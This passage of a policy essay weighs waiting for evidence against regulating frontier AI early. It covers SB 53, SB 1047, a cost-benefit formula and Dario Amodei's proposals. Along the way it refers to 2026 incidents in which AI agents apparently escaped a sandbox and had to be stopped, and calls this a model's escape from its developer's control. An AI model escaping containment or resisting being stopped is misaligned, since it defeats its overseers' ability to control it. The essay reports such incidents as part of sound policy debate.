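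The courts' experience gives some support to waiting before making rules. By 2026 judges had seen hundreds of real briefs, and Florida's rule on whether cited cases exist and the Tenth Circuit's list of checks were better designed than most orders from 2023. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for frontier AI, praising SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

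Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower. If so, institutions should have some time to learn from incidents. They still want institutional reform, and call societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, a modest example of resilience that would have helped whatever law was in force.

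On the other side, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and it proposes starting with rules that produce evidence. Stephen Casper asked for this kind of evidence after the Hugging Face incident: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents had been told to do, and how much effort it took to stop them. Arnold and Llerena list these questions, none of which California's four-item report has to answer.

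Both sides can cite the dispute over California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now believes it would have covered the OpenAI incident. He is not a neutral judge, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the flaw in the sandbox. But his critics were wrong to treat a model's escape from its developer's control as science fiction. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

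Some people hope for a "warning shot", an incident that is bad enough to prompt action but falls short of a disaster. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubted in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that governments would respond well, since even the COVID-19 pandemic had not led them to ban risky research on viruses. The events of 2026 were more encouraging. California's attorney general opened an investigation, OpenAI changed its position on SB 53, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the internet. Most of these steps were voluntary, though, and the companies can reverse theirs.

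A simple calculation helps to separate the rules worth adopting early from those that need more evidence. Ignoring what a rule teaches, it is worth its cost if

*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that risk the rule removes, and *c* is what the rule costs each year. Take a 1% chance, a loss of $1 billion (the lowest property damage that the state laws count as catastrophic) and a rule that removes a tenth of the risk. The benefit is $1 million a year. A broader duty to report incidents might cost little more than that, and it would also produce information. A rule that delayed the whole industry at a cost of $1 billion a year would need a loss of $1 trillion to break even.

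Disagreements about frontier AI are mostly about *p* and *L*, and waiting will not settle *p* if even ten years without an incident are too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. With false citations, by contrast, judges could observe the frequency and the damage within a couple of years. Waiting for failures, as courts usually do, is therefore a reasonable approach to rules about how agents behave on websites, but a poor one for rules about theft of model weights.

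### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law for frontier laboratories that goes well beyond reporting. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted this.

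David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can afford assessments and embedded evaluators more easily than newcomers, and a company that helps write the tests may write ones it already passes.

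The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. A government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic, and a required wait before using a stronger model would most restrict whichever company had the strongest one. Existing state laws also place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same. The risk of capture is greater in the details, especially who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who decides what they may publish. Illinois already bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and that rule would address Sacks's charge better than an assurance from Amodei would.

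The proposed wait may also be too short for its purpose, which is to give people time to find a model's faults before they rely on it to build another. Anthropic took two months to detect and report a single false tip on a public website, which would use up all of a 60-day wait.
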